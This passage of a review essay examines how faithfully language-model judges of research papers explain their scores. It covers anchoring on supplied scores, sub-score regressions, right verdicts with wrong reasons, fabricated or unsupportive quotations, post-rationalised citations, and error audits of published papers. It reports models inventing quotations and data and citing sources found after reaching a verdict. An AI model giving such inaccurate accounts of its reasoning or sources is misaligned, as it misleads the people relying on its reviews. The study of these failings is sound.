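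Preiss and Yang used software to label each sentence of the reviews, to see whether the text changed along with the scores. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed 98 papers under three settings, producing 294 pairs of reviews. Without a supplied score, the model scored too low in 68 of the reviews and too high in 82. Supplying a score corrected 31 of the low scores and 38 of the high ones.

When a low score rose to the experts' level, the review became more favourable. The share of sentences about strengths minus the share about weaknesses rose by a median of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points when the score stayed too low. When a high score fell to the experts' level, the share of sentences calling the work novel or world-leading fell by 6.4 points, but it rose by 4.3 points when the score stayed too high.

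Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the supplied score. The model scored 144 reviews correctly on its own and about 162 when given the correct score. Since 69 of the 162 were newly corrected, only about 93 of the original 144 stayed correct, and about 51 became wrong. Randomness or a reaction to the altered prompt could have caused these errors, and either could also have produced some of the corrections. Running the prompt twice without the correct score would show how much a review changes when its score changes by chance.

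### The experts' score without the experts' reasons

Preiss and Yang also compared the models' reviews with the experts' reports point by point, counting partial coverage as half. The reviews covered 76% to 79% of the strengths the experts had named, but only 20% to 24% of the weaknesses.

The figure for strengths covers papers that the models had scored too low, and the figure for weaknesses covers papers they had scored too high. A model that scores a paper too high has probably missed some of its weaknesses, so the models may cover weaknesses better on a typical paper.

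But correcting the score hardly helped the models identify the experts' reasons for it. Reviews covered 24% of the weaknesses the experts had identified where the supplied score had brought the model's score down to the experts' level, and 20% where it had not. For criticisms of method, coverage was lower in the corrected cases, at 10% compared with 16%.

The models' criticisms also differed from the experts'. Limited practical impact accounted for 14.5% of the experts' reasons for a lower score but 3.6% of the models', and limited international significance for 12.9% of the experts' and 2.0% of the models'. Langfeldt and colleagues saw a similar case, in which a departmental reviewer judged a study useful only where it was carried out, but the models still praised its international importance. Authors rarely write that their work matters only locally, so a model that relies on the paper's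 own account will seldom conclude this.

Preiss and Yang's experiment shows that a supplied number can steer the written case, at least in some reviews. This bears on faithfulness, but it doesn't settle whether the reviews were faithful, because the result has at least three explanations:

- The number fixed the score, and the model wrote a review to suit it.
- The number led the model to look for different evidence, and that evidence changed the score.
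- The number changed the score and the review separately.

In the second case, the review would describe part of what produced the score, but it would be incomplete if it omitted the supplied number. A tester could tell the cases apart by editing the review's criticisms before the model gives its score and checking whether the score changes.

All three models are also old, dating from 2024, and two have only 8 billion and 10 billion parameters. Another model, Qwen3-32B, extracted and matched the points, and Preiss and Yang say that experts still need to check its output.

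### Do the sub-scores explain the overall score?

Scores for separate criteria are easier to test than prose. *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text* (2026) includes a rule to average the scores for originality, significance and rigour when a REF-style review gives no overall score. The rule makes sense only if a judge's overall score normally follows from those three.

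A tester can check by having the judge score many papers and fitting a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the overall score from the others:

overall = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × originality + *b*₂ × significance + *b*₃ × rigour + *e*

Here *e* is the error left over for each paper. The test looks at how large these errors are compared with the spread of the overall scores:

unexplained share = variance of *e* ÷ variance of the overall scores

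Suppose the judge's overall scores have a variance of 0.50 and the errors have a variance of 0.20. Then a fixed weighted sum of the judge's own criteria leaves 40% of the variation in its overall scores unexplained.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) ran this test on judges that compared chatbots' answers to 500 difficult questions. Each judge rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. A more flexible formula, in which criteria could interact, explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more, and the figures below include that gain.

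| Judge | Unexplained share of the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow their own rubric. Their figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers prompted each judge to consider how much every criterion should matter for the kind of question asked. A judge that followed this instruction would give correctness more weight for a maths problem than for a poem, so one set of weights for all questions would fit badly. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever their software couldn't read a verdict, and these ties would look like unexplained variation.

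A small unexplained share doesn't prove that the breakdown is faithful either. A judge might reach an overall verdict first and then choose sub-scores to match it. The regression would then fit almost perfectly, even though the sub-scores played no part in the verdict.

The study found signs of such a general impression. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, so a judge that favoured an answer for its style nearly always favoured it for correctness too. When criteria are this closely correlated, a regression can't show which of them influenced the score.

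### Nine criteria that behaved like one

*Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) found a milder version of this in judgements of peer reviews. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3,563 reviews of machine learning papers on nine criteria, such as whether the reviewer cited specific evidence, handled uncertainty well and made claims that the authors could refute. The model was given the reviews but not the papers, so it could assess how well a reviewer argued but not whether the criticisms were correct.

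Chen and colleagues looked for the weighted combination of the nine scores that captured the most variation across 1,155 reviews written by people. If the nine criteria were unrelated and their scores equally spread, the best combination would capture about 11% of the variation. It captured 65%, and no other combination was large enough to count as a second factor by the usual rule. They interpret this as the judge failing to measure nine different things.

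The reviews themselves may partly explain why scores on different criteria rise together. A reviewer who takes the time to cite evidence probably also reasons more carefully, so an accurate judge would score that review highly on both. Testing this requires versions of a review that differ on only one criterion. If adding specific evidence also raised a review's score for handling uncertainty, the judge would not be scoring the two criteria separately.

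Length accounted for much of the apparent quality. The sample included 101 reviews by Stanford's Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, which averaged 3.50 out of 5 on overall reasoning quality, compared with 2.86 for human reviews. After the researchers adjusted for length and venue, the gap fell from about 0.65 to 0.17, a 74% reduction that was probably due mostly to length. The regression treats Stanford's system as its own venue, so it can't separate the effect of that venue from the effect of being an AI review.

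For 35 papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two reviews of similar length, one built around a serious, checkable fault and the other around minor requests. A Claude judge then gave the review about the serious fault the higher score in 33 of the 35 pairs, so it was not responding to length alone. This is encouraging, but the writer and the judge came from the same model family, and nobody had confirmed that the faults were real.

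The judge also sorted reviews into four types, such as mainly impressionistic or mainly analytical. To see whether another model would choose the same type, Chen and colleagues used *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely agreed about which reviews showed real analysis. They chose the same type for 33% of 85 reviews, with a kappa of 0.14, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. That kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 22% by chance, since (0.33 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.14.

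Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed much better with itself when run twice (0.77), and even with OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.58), than with its successor. A model's consistency with itself therefore does not reliably show whether its successor will apply the criteria the same way. The choice of model also matters on other tasks. It caused more variation than the prompt or the rating scale in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which tested ten reasoning models on rating sentences and checking answers. An auditor who changes models halfway through a project should rescore the earlier papers.

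### Criteria that stay apart

A model's scores for different criteria don't always rise and fall together. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from the main finance conferences of 2024, scoring each paper overall and on originality, significance, correctness and exposition. Its correctness scores were almost unrelated to its scores for originality (a correlation of 0.05) and significance (−0.08). The model seems to have made at least two separate judgements, one about whether a paper was right and another about whether it mattered.

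The overall score correlated with each of the four criteria at between 0.48 and 0.62. Correctness and significance were nearly unrelated, so together they explain at least about half of the variation in the overall score. This suggests that the criteria account for a good part of GPT-4o's verdicts on finance papers, though it is again unknown whether the criteria influenced the overall score or the reverse.

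Lu and colleagues checked whether the model's separate scores predicted which papers appeared in the top three finance journals within two years. Higher scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but higher scores for originality and significance did not. When they also gave the model a well-known guide for referees that stresses importance, only the correctness score still predicted publication. GPT-5's correctness score also predicted publication, while its scores for originality and significance did not.

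Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters. Their data don't fully support this, because only 18 of the 276 papers in the main analysis were published in those journals. GPT-5's significance score had a positive but uncertain relation to publication, so a larger sample might show that the score is somewhat informative. The separate scores are more useful to readers of such reviews than the overall score, which mixes judgements that differ in value.

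### Good reviews beside uninformative scores

A review can contain sensible criticisms that have little effect on its score. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, compared reviews by three models with human reviews of 50 papers submitted to ICLR, the machine learning conference. The models wrote each section of the review with access to the earlier sections, which should have encouraged consistency.

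Llama 4 Scout gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 out of 10 and rejected ones 8.03. Its reviews still contained some of the human reviewers' concerns, including 22% of those classed as essential. The scores were so uniform that the criticisms can't have made much difference to them.

A highly rated review can come with an unreliable score. GPT-5, acting as the judge, rated Qwen3-VL-235B's reviews 5.8 out of 7 on average and the human reviews 3.5, but Qwen3-VL-235B's scores for papers had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.13). GPT-5's own scores for papers were too generous but correlated better with the human scores (0.62). GPT-5 may have favoured reviews written like its own when judging them.

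The models' reviews covered more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than a single human reviewer did, but mostly because they were so long. GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 did about as well as human reviewers. A long list of faults therefore doesn't show that the model weighed them well. Expert audits have separately tested whether the faults are real.

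A model can also give scores similar to people's while emphasising different concerns. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 300 ICLR papers. For rejected papers, the median score was 4 from GPT-5.4, Claude and the human reviewers. But over the whole sample, the models more often complained that papers compared their methods with too few alternatives, while people more often raised how much computation the methods needed. These counts of complaints don't show which complaint decided a score.

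### Whether people's criteria run together

Human reviewers may also let a general impression colour every criterion, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. If so, it would be unfair to fault only models for failing to score criteria separately. People are not an ideal standard. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that referees' recommendations on the same paper disagree widely. They also cite an experiment in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript by an unknown author, but only 23% did so when they saw a Nobel laureate's name. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI systems, found that model judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were.

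This evidence supports part of the reply, but it concerns bias and consistency, and a judge could be perfectly consistent while giving every criterion the same score. None of these studies applied the regression or the search for a common factor to human reviewers' scores, so they can't show whether people distinguish between criteria better than models do. This would be fairly easy to test, because ICLR reviewers score soundness, presentation and contribution separately from their overall rating, and the conference publishes the scores.

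The limited evidence on written reasons slightly favours people over models. In Preiss and Yang's data, three themes (limited generalisability, the scale of the evidence, and method) made up 74% of the models' reasons for a lower score, compared with 50% of the experts'. Langfeldt and colleagues also found the human reports more specific and more varied.

Even if people are just as prone to the halo effect, their errors may do less damage in a large audit. Reviewers form different impressions of a paper, so some of their errors cancel out when an editor combines their scores, but a single model has the same tendencies with every paper. Adding more models as judges helps less if they are closely related. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after the researchers adjusted for how each judge used the scale.

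## Right verdicts with wrong reasons, and quotations that do not support the claim

An auditor looking for faulty papers may not care what produced a model's verdict, as long as the stated reason is true. If the model calls a trial unsound because a third of the patients dropped out, the auditor can check the dropout rate. But a study that scores only verdicts will count that verdict as correct even if nobody dropped out and the trial is unsound for a different reason.

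### Two ways to score the same answers

Suppose a judge reads 100 papers, each with one known fault. It calls 80 of them faulty, but names the known fault in only 50.

| Judge's answer | Papers | Right by verdict | Right by reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, and names the known fault | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty, but names something else | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Sound | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Recall** | | **80%** | **50%** |

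Luck may explain many of the judge's correct verdicts on the 30 papers where it named something other than the listed fault. If it also called 60 out of 100 sound papers faulty, it would be calling most papers faulty whether or not they were. Counting a verdict as correct only when the judge names the listed fault removes much of this luck, but it can be too strict, because a paper may have a second fault that nobody has listed.

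*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) measured the gap between right verdicts and right reasons on coding benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks that developers use to compare models. The makers of these benchmarks had published corrected versions, so the researchers knew which of the original tasks were defective and why. They built a test, Task Verification Bench, from the original tasks and counted a detection only if the model identified the defect the makers had acknowledged. Scoring by verdict alone overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, identified the acknowledged defect 35% to 60% of the time. When it also had access to the software that runs the tasks, it tended to attribute the benchmark's defects to its own code.

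Extra help can improve verdicts more than reasons. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models looked for the first wrong step in written solutions to problems. Giving them the answer cut the share of faulty solutions they missed from 38.3% to 16.5%, but the share they flagged too late, at a step after the real error, rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. By subtraction, they named the right step in about 26% of faulty solutions without the answer and 38% with it. Recall therefore rose by 22 points when scored by verdict and by 12 when scored by reason. Counting near misses as hits would not improve the models' results relative to chance, because random picks gained even more from the looser standard.

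A judge can also cite the right sentence without detecting whether it is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on clinical notes with and without an error. When a model correctly said that a note contained an error, the evidence it cited overlapped with the erroneous sentence 87%, 70%, 69% and 42% of the time on the four datasets, well above chance. But models often said the corrected note contained an error too. On one dataset, they cited the relevant sentence in both versions in an average of 38% of the pairs where they called both wrong. Reviews of research papers show a similar weakness. In *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026), reviews mentioned a flawed element 57.9% of the time and the nearest element without a flaw 53.6% of the time.

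### Reasons given for correct verdicts

Other researchers have measured how often a correct verdict comes with a correct reason. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose between two short answers to questions in medicine, law, maths and other subjects. GPT-4o had planted one error in the worse answer: an invented fact, a reversed piece of logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. When a model chose the better answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked its rationale, given both answers and the type of error. The rationale passed if it named the specific error, and failed if it named a different one or only called one answer "more accurate".

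On 245 hard pairs, 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's rationales passed, compared with 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The 95% confidence intervals, 11% to 78% and 50% to 100%, are too wide to show a difference between the models. The percentages would fit samples as small as 4 rationales out of 9 and 5 out of 6. In a larger sample from the whole test, Claude accepted 622 of 700 rationales (89%), so these judges usually gave the right reason when they chose the right answer.

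One person reviewed all 78 rationales that Claude had rejected and 42 that it had accepted. The reviewer agreed with every acceptance but overturned 10 rejections, which would raise the pass rate to about 90%. The reviewer could see Claude's decisions, which probably increased the agreement. Six of those 10 rationales concerned a missing qualification, where the judge has to name something that isn't in the text.

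A pass rate based only on correct verdicts can make a weak judge look better than it is. On the hard pairs, GPT-4o mini chose the better answer only about 27% of the time, and its rationales passed in 75% of those cases. It therefore gave a right verdict with a right reason about 20% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the example of the 100 faulty papers, the same calculation gives 80% × 62.5% = 50%.

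Neither Task Verification Bench nor this test used research papers. The answers that Li, Liu and colleagues used were a few sentences long and differed by one planted error, so a judge had far fewer chances to make a mistake than it would with a paper.

### Bias ratings, extracted data and excluded studies

In systematic reviews, reviewers rate each study's *risk of bias*, the risk that its design or conduct distorted the result, by answering a fixed set of questions. Leucuța, Urda-Cîmpean and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, put 11 such questions about each of ten papers to four models, including ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3. The models answered and then gave their reasons. Two experts agreed on the right answers, and the researchers counted a model's answer as correct only if its argument was also sound.

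By that standard, 73.0% of the answers were correct. Another 3.0% matched the experts' answer but gave a bad argument, which is about one in 25 of all matching answers. This happened most often with Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 6.4% of all cases.

The gap is much smaller than on the coding benchmarks, probably because the questions are narrow. A judge asked whether a paper has any fault can answer correctly while naming the wrong fault, but there are few wrong reasons for correctly saying that researchers chose a test's threshold in advance. The models still made some basic reasoning errors. Some reversed the direction of blinding, concluding that the second examiner didn't know the first's results because the first didn't know the second's. Others took the word "cross-sectional" as proof that patients had both tests at about the same time.

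The reason given for excluding a study is usually a category, such as "unrelated to the vaccine". *LitAutoScreener* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with human screeners on 1,133 records about respiratory syncytial virus vaccines. The models' decisions were right about 99% of the time, and their reasons for exclusion matched the human ones 95% to 99% of the time. Some mismatches may not be errors, since a paper can fail two criteria and the tool checks them in sequence. Others clearly were errors, such as Kimi's failure to classify a study of virus strains in a Spanish hospital as unrelated to the vaccine.

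*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. Three OpenAI models rated the risk of bias in 97 trials from a review of mental health programmes and explained each answer. Software then searched each trial report for the five passages that best matched the question, answer and explanation. GPT-5 decided whether these passages supported the answer and quoted the text it relied on.

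The table compares the three studies. For Leucuța and colleagues, the last column counts answers where both the verdict and the reason were right. For the other two, it shows how accurate or well supported the reasons were, separately from the verdicts.

| Study and model | Verdict right | Reason right or supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leucuța and colleagues, four models, risk of bias | 75.9% | 73.0% |
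| Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o, exclusion | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Tao and colleagues, Kimi, exclusion | 98.9% | 94.8% |
| Tao and colleagues, DeepSeek, exclusion | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5, risk of bias | 89.5% | 65.5% |

If 89.5% of GPT-5's answers were right and 34.5% lacked support, then at least 24% of them must have been right but unsupported. (The verdict figure counts only broad agreement with the human reviewers. Liang and colleagues' abstract puts this at 90% to 98% across all areas of bias, but their detailed results show about 80% in two of the five.)

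An explanation marked "unsupported" may still be true, because the search relied on shared words and could miss a paraphrase. Support rose steadily as the search returned one, three and then five passages. If the explanation is that the report never mentions something, five passages can't confirm it. Automatic checkers also tend to reject too much. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 cases in which automatic checkers had failed to accept a supported claim, and traced 91% of them to excessive strictness or missed passages. However, GPT-5 was checking its own answers as well as the other models', and Liang and colleagues report no human check of its decisions. The true rate of support is probably higher than 65.5%, but it's hard to say by how much.

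For data extraction, in which a model copies figures such as the number of participants from a paper into a table, most of the evidence concerns only the values. Error rates in the five studies covered by *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (2025) ranged from 4% to 31%. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* reports that models have made up participant numbers, and that users can't locate where in the document a value came from. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) reports that several extraction studies let models assess their own output.

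Published reviews already depend on such decisions. For *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 excluded 339 of 436 records, and the researchers did not confirm each decision at the time. They later rescreened a random 100 of the excluded records and found two that should have been kept, which suggests about seven wrong exclusions in all. The rescreening did not check the reasons for the exclusions.

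### Quotations that do not exist

Asking the judge to quote the paper is only a partial remedy, though it lets a reader look up the words. The quoted passage may not be in the paper, or it may be there but not support the claim. Even a passage that supports the claim may have played no part in the verdict, because the judge may have found it afterwards.

Models vary widely in how often they misquote a document they have been given. In *VetScore* (2026), models answered veterinary questions and quoted their sources. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts, 93% matched the source exactly, compared with 80% of GPT-5.4's and 42% of Mistral Small 4's. Most mismatches were harmless. GPT-5.4 often shortened passages with an ellipsis, and 93% of its excerpts matched under looser matching that allowed this. Mistral Small 4 paraphrased about 23% of its excerpts but fabricated more than 14%.

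Results were worse for interview data in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), where over half of the quotations that Microsoft's Copilot supplied from qualitative studies were altered or fabricated. The human researchers' quotations were typically correct. Rates for invented references measure a different problem. In *GhostCite* (2026), 50.3% of about 332,000 references that models produced were invalid, but a model judging a paper has the text to copy from.

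### Real passages that prove too little

The strongest recent models rarely invent quotations, but they often quote too little. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked the wording, ignoring small differences in formatting. Another model, shown only the question, the claim and its quotations, then judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim. The last column shows the results after the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations.

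| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5's quotations supported 97.7% of the remaining claims at least in part, and the guidelines themselves fully supported most of them. Usually, the quotation left out details that were in the claim. For example, the model might claim that "a computer randomly assigned 120 adults to two groups" but quote only "participants were randomly assigned". Longer claims account for only some of the low scores.

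An auditor needs to know which part of a claim lacks support. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses a five-step scale that distinguishes between claims that omit a critical qualifier, claims whose source is barely relevant, and outright fabrications. For example, if a judge writes that a treatment failed but quotes a sentence about its failure in patients over 80, the judge has omitted a qualifier that changes the finding.

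### Passages found after the verdict

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term *post-rationalization* for when a model settles on an answer and then finds a document to cite for it. They tested Command R+, a model trained to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. They took a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for the same statement, it was probably matching words rather than citing the source of its answer.

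The model cited the altered document 57% of the time when the document was relevant but had not been cited before, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document. These figures cover only one model, now old, and only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on small Qwen models and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

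Planting words in a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained to find correct answers did no better overall.

The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. Counting any citation to the altered passage, the rate was 79% to 90% with planted words and 100% without them, so the planted words did not raise it. The fall from 57% to about 14% on relevant but uncited passages, using questions from the same collection, is not evidence of progress, because Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model and counted every case, including those where the statement did not reappear. Both experiments also miss any after-the-fact citation that a few planted words can't move.

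*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests this more directly by replacing a fact with a false one throughout the supplied passages and running the model again. If the answer still contains the original fact, the model was relying on memory. A similar test would work for a model that judges research. Suppose the model calls the back-pain trial too small and quotes "120 adults". The auditor changes 120 to 1,200 throughout the paper. If the model still calls the trial too small, the quoted number did not decide the verdict. Reliance on memory is a particular risk with famous papers, because the model may have learned about their faults from published criticism and then selected a passage to quote.

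A quotation found after a claim was made can still help an auditor check whether the fault is real, but it is poor evidence of what the judge will flag in the next paper. The new search that raised Claude Opus 5's support from 37.1% to 85.1% also found its quotations after the claims were made.

### What an exact-match check can catch

Comparing a quotation with the document takes little computation, and a strict comparison catches invented passages and changed words, including a missing "not". It also rejects accurate quotations that contain an ellipsis or differ in formatting, so developers often loosen it. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that searches for earlier work that undermines a paper's claim to novelty, accepts a partial match if at least 60% of the words in a segment agree. If it can't verify a quotation, it withdraws the finding that the earlier work refutes the claim. This protects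 authors from accusations based on invented text, but the 60% threshold could also accept a quotation that omits a "not".

A quotation can match the paper word for word and still not support the judge's claim. For example, the sentence "patients knew which treatment they received" may come from a paragraph criticising somebody else's trial. The judge may also have left out the next sentence, which says that a blinded examiner measured the outcome.

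Missing information causes a different problem, because there is no passage to quote. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), a model caught 86% to 91% of the flaws that appeared in the text but only 45% of the omissions. Requiring a quotation for every fault would make omissions even harder to report and might lead the judge to quote something irrelevant.

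*Veritas* (2026), which audits the programs that grade AI agents, first checks that the line of code a finding cites exists and contains what the finding describes. Where possible, the auditors then run a counterexample to see whether the grading program fails. In one set of 82 tasks, this test confirmed a defect in 27. Findings based only on reading the code added another 35 tasks, for a total of 62, and some of those 35 may well be defective too. Research papers seldom allow such a test, so a person who knows the field usually has to read the cited passage in context and decide whether the fault is real.

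## Audits of published papers, and what experts found when they checked the flags

A model can flag faults in papers much faster than experts can check them, so auditors of the published literature have people check only a sample of the flags. The results depend on how the auditors chose the sample and who checked it.

### How an audit works

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) describe a typical pipeline, which they ran on 2,500 AI papers using GPT-5. GPT-5 first reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid steps in a proof, or numbers that differ between the text and a table. In a second call, it re-examines each item, drops those that seem to be false alarms, and marks a flag as "potentially substantive" if the mistake could change a result or mislead a typical reader. A smaller model sorts the flags by type, and GPT-5 proposes corrections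 in a last call. The prompts tell the model not to comment on novelty, writing quality or the choice of experiments. These automated steps cost less than $0.50 per paper. Human experts then check a sample of the flags and decide whether each mistake is real.

Experts can estimate precision by checking the flags on ordinary published papers. Estimating recall requires a list of all the errors in a paper, which nobody has for ordinary papers, so testers plant errors or use papers with known errors. An audit may therefore report precision from one set of papers and recall from another, and neither figure necessarily holds for the literature as a whole.

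### Two tests from 2025

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from 83 papers in ten research areas. The papers contained 91 errors serious enough for a correction or retraction, all of which the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The researchers ran each of ten models eight times on every paper. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

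The precision figure is probably too low. Son and colleagues counted a flag as right only if it matched one of the 91 listed errors in both location and description. Their figures imply that o3 raised roughly 300 flags per run, so even if it had found all 91 errors, its precision would have been only about 30%. They defend the matching rule by arguing from their case studies that models were highly unlikely to have flagged real errors outside the list. But Bianchi and colleagues later confirmed more than four mistakes per paper in the AI papers they checked, most of them minor, and flags like those would have counted as false under SPOT's rule.

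For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages in papers from a machine learning conference so that a key claim no longer held. This produced 713 test cases with one planted error each. The models under test then ranked the passages they thought most likely to contain a major error. GPT-5 did best. Its top three passages included the planted error 19.2% of the time, and its top ten included it 39.1% of the time. The test doesn't measure precision, because nobody checked whether the other passages the models listed contained real errors.

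Both tests used models that are now far behind the best, so their results are mainly useful for showing how quickly detection has improved.

### 316 flags in 60 papers

Bianchi and colleagues drew their papers at random from two leading machine learning conferences, ICLR (1,600 papers) and NeurIPS (500), and from the journal TMLR (400). Their checker raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper. Of these, 54.0% concerned mathematics, 31.4% the text, 9.3% tables and figures, and 5.3% cross-references, such as a pointer to the wrong equation.

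To measure precision, the researchers randomly selected 60 papers from those with at least one potentially substantive flag and divided the papers among themselves. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flags in these papers, a precision of 83.2%.

This is good evidence that the checker finds real mistakes, but the people who adjudicated the flags had also built the checker and could read its argument for each flag, which may have made them more willing to agree. The sample also gives no direct evidence about precision in the roughly 73% of the 2,500 papers that had no potentially substantive flag. Precision could be higher there if minor slips are easier to identify, but it could also be lower.

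The checker was less reliable at judging how serious a mistake was. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62 of these. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with one another about how serious a mistake was.

To measure recall, the researchers took five papers they had co-written and made three copies of each, with six planted mistakes per copy. They ran the checker on every copy three times. On average, it found 60.0% of the 90 mistakes, ranging from 66.7% of those in formulas to 53.8% of those in cross-references.

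Most of the false flags came from unusual notation or from the software that converts a PDF into text. One paper correctly stated that an error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the sample size *n* grows. The software dropped the square root, so the checker flagged the rate as wrong. In another paper, the checker misread the indentation of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". A second call to the model may not catch such errors if it works from the same faulty text.

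The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers give a checker more to flag, so Bianchi and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, and the average still rose. Mistakes may well have become more common, but a sample of 60 papers, spread over several years and three venues, is too small to show whether the checker's precision stayed the same.

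### Why 99.2% is not an error rate

The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers, or 99.2%. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports this correctly in the text, but the headline translates as "99.2% of top journals have problems", which applies the figure to journals instead of papers.

Any checker that raises this many flags will flag nearly every paper, whether or not the flags are right. If an average of 4.66 flags per paper were scattered at random, the share of papers with no flags would be *e*<sup>−4.66</sup>, or about 0.9%, so about 99.1% would have at least one. The share with at least one real mistake depends on precision:

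share of papers with a correct flag = 1 − *e*<sup>−(flags per paper × precision)</sup>

About 98% of papers would have at least one correct flag at the measured precision of 83.2%, compared with only 69% at a precision of 25%. The headline figure would be 99% in both cases, because it counts every paper with at least one flag, correct or not.

If the measured precision holds for the whole corpus, nearly all the papers contain an objective mistake. But most of these mistakes are minor, and the 99.2% figure counts a wrong equation number the same as a false theorem. The share of papers with a potentially substantive flag was much lower, at 23.8% for ICLR, 30.8% for NeurIPS and 36.0% for TMLR. These percentages also include unconfirmed flags.

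A real error rate would have to correct for both false flags and missed mistakes:

mistakes per paper ≈ flags per paper × precision ÷ recall

With the study's figures, this gives 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. The recall figure, 0.60, is the weakest part of this estimate because it comes from mistakes the researchers planted in five of their own papers. If real mistakes are harder to find than planted ones, the true number is higher.

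Weaker models can also flag nearly everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three downloadable models on articles from eight journals, asking whether each article contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles. Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The rate depended much more on the model than on the journal, which suggests that the answers reflected each model's tendency to answer yes more than the quality of the papers. A model that flags almost every paper has almost perfect recall, but its flags don't help an auditor pick out the flawed papers.

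### Recent models find nearly all planted errors

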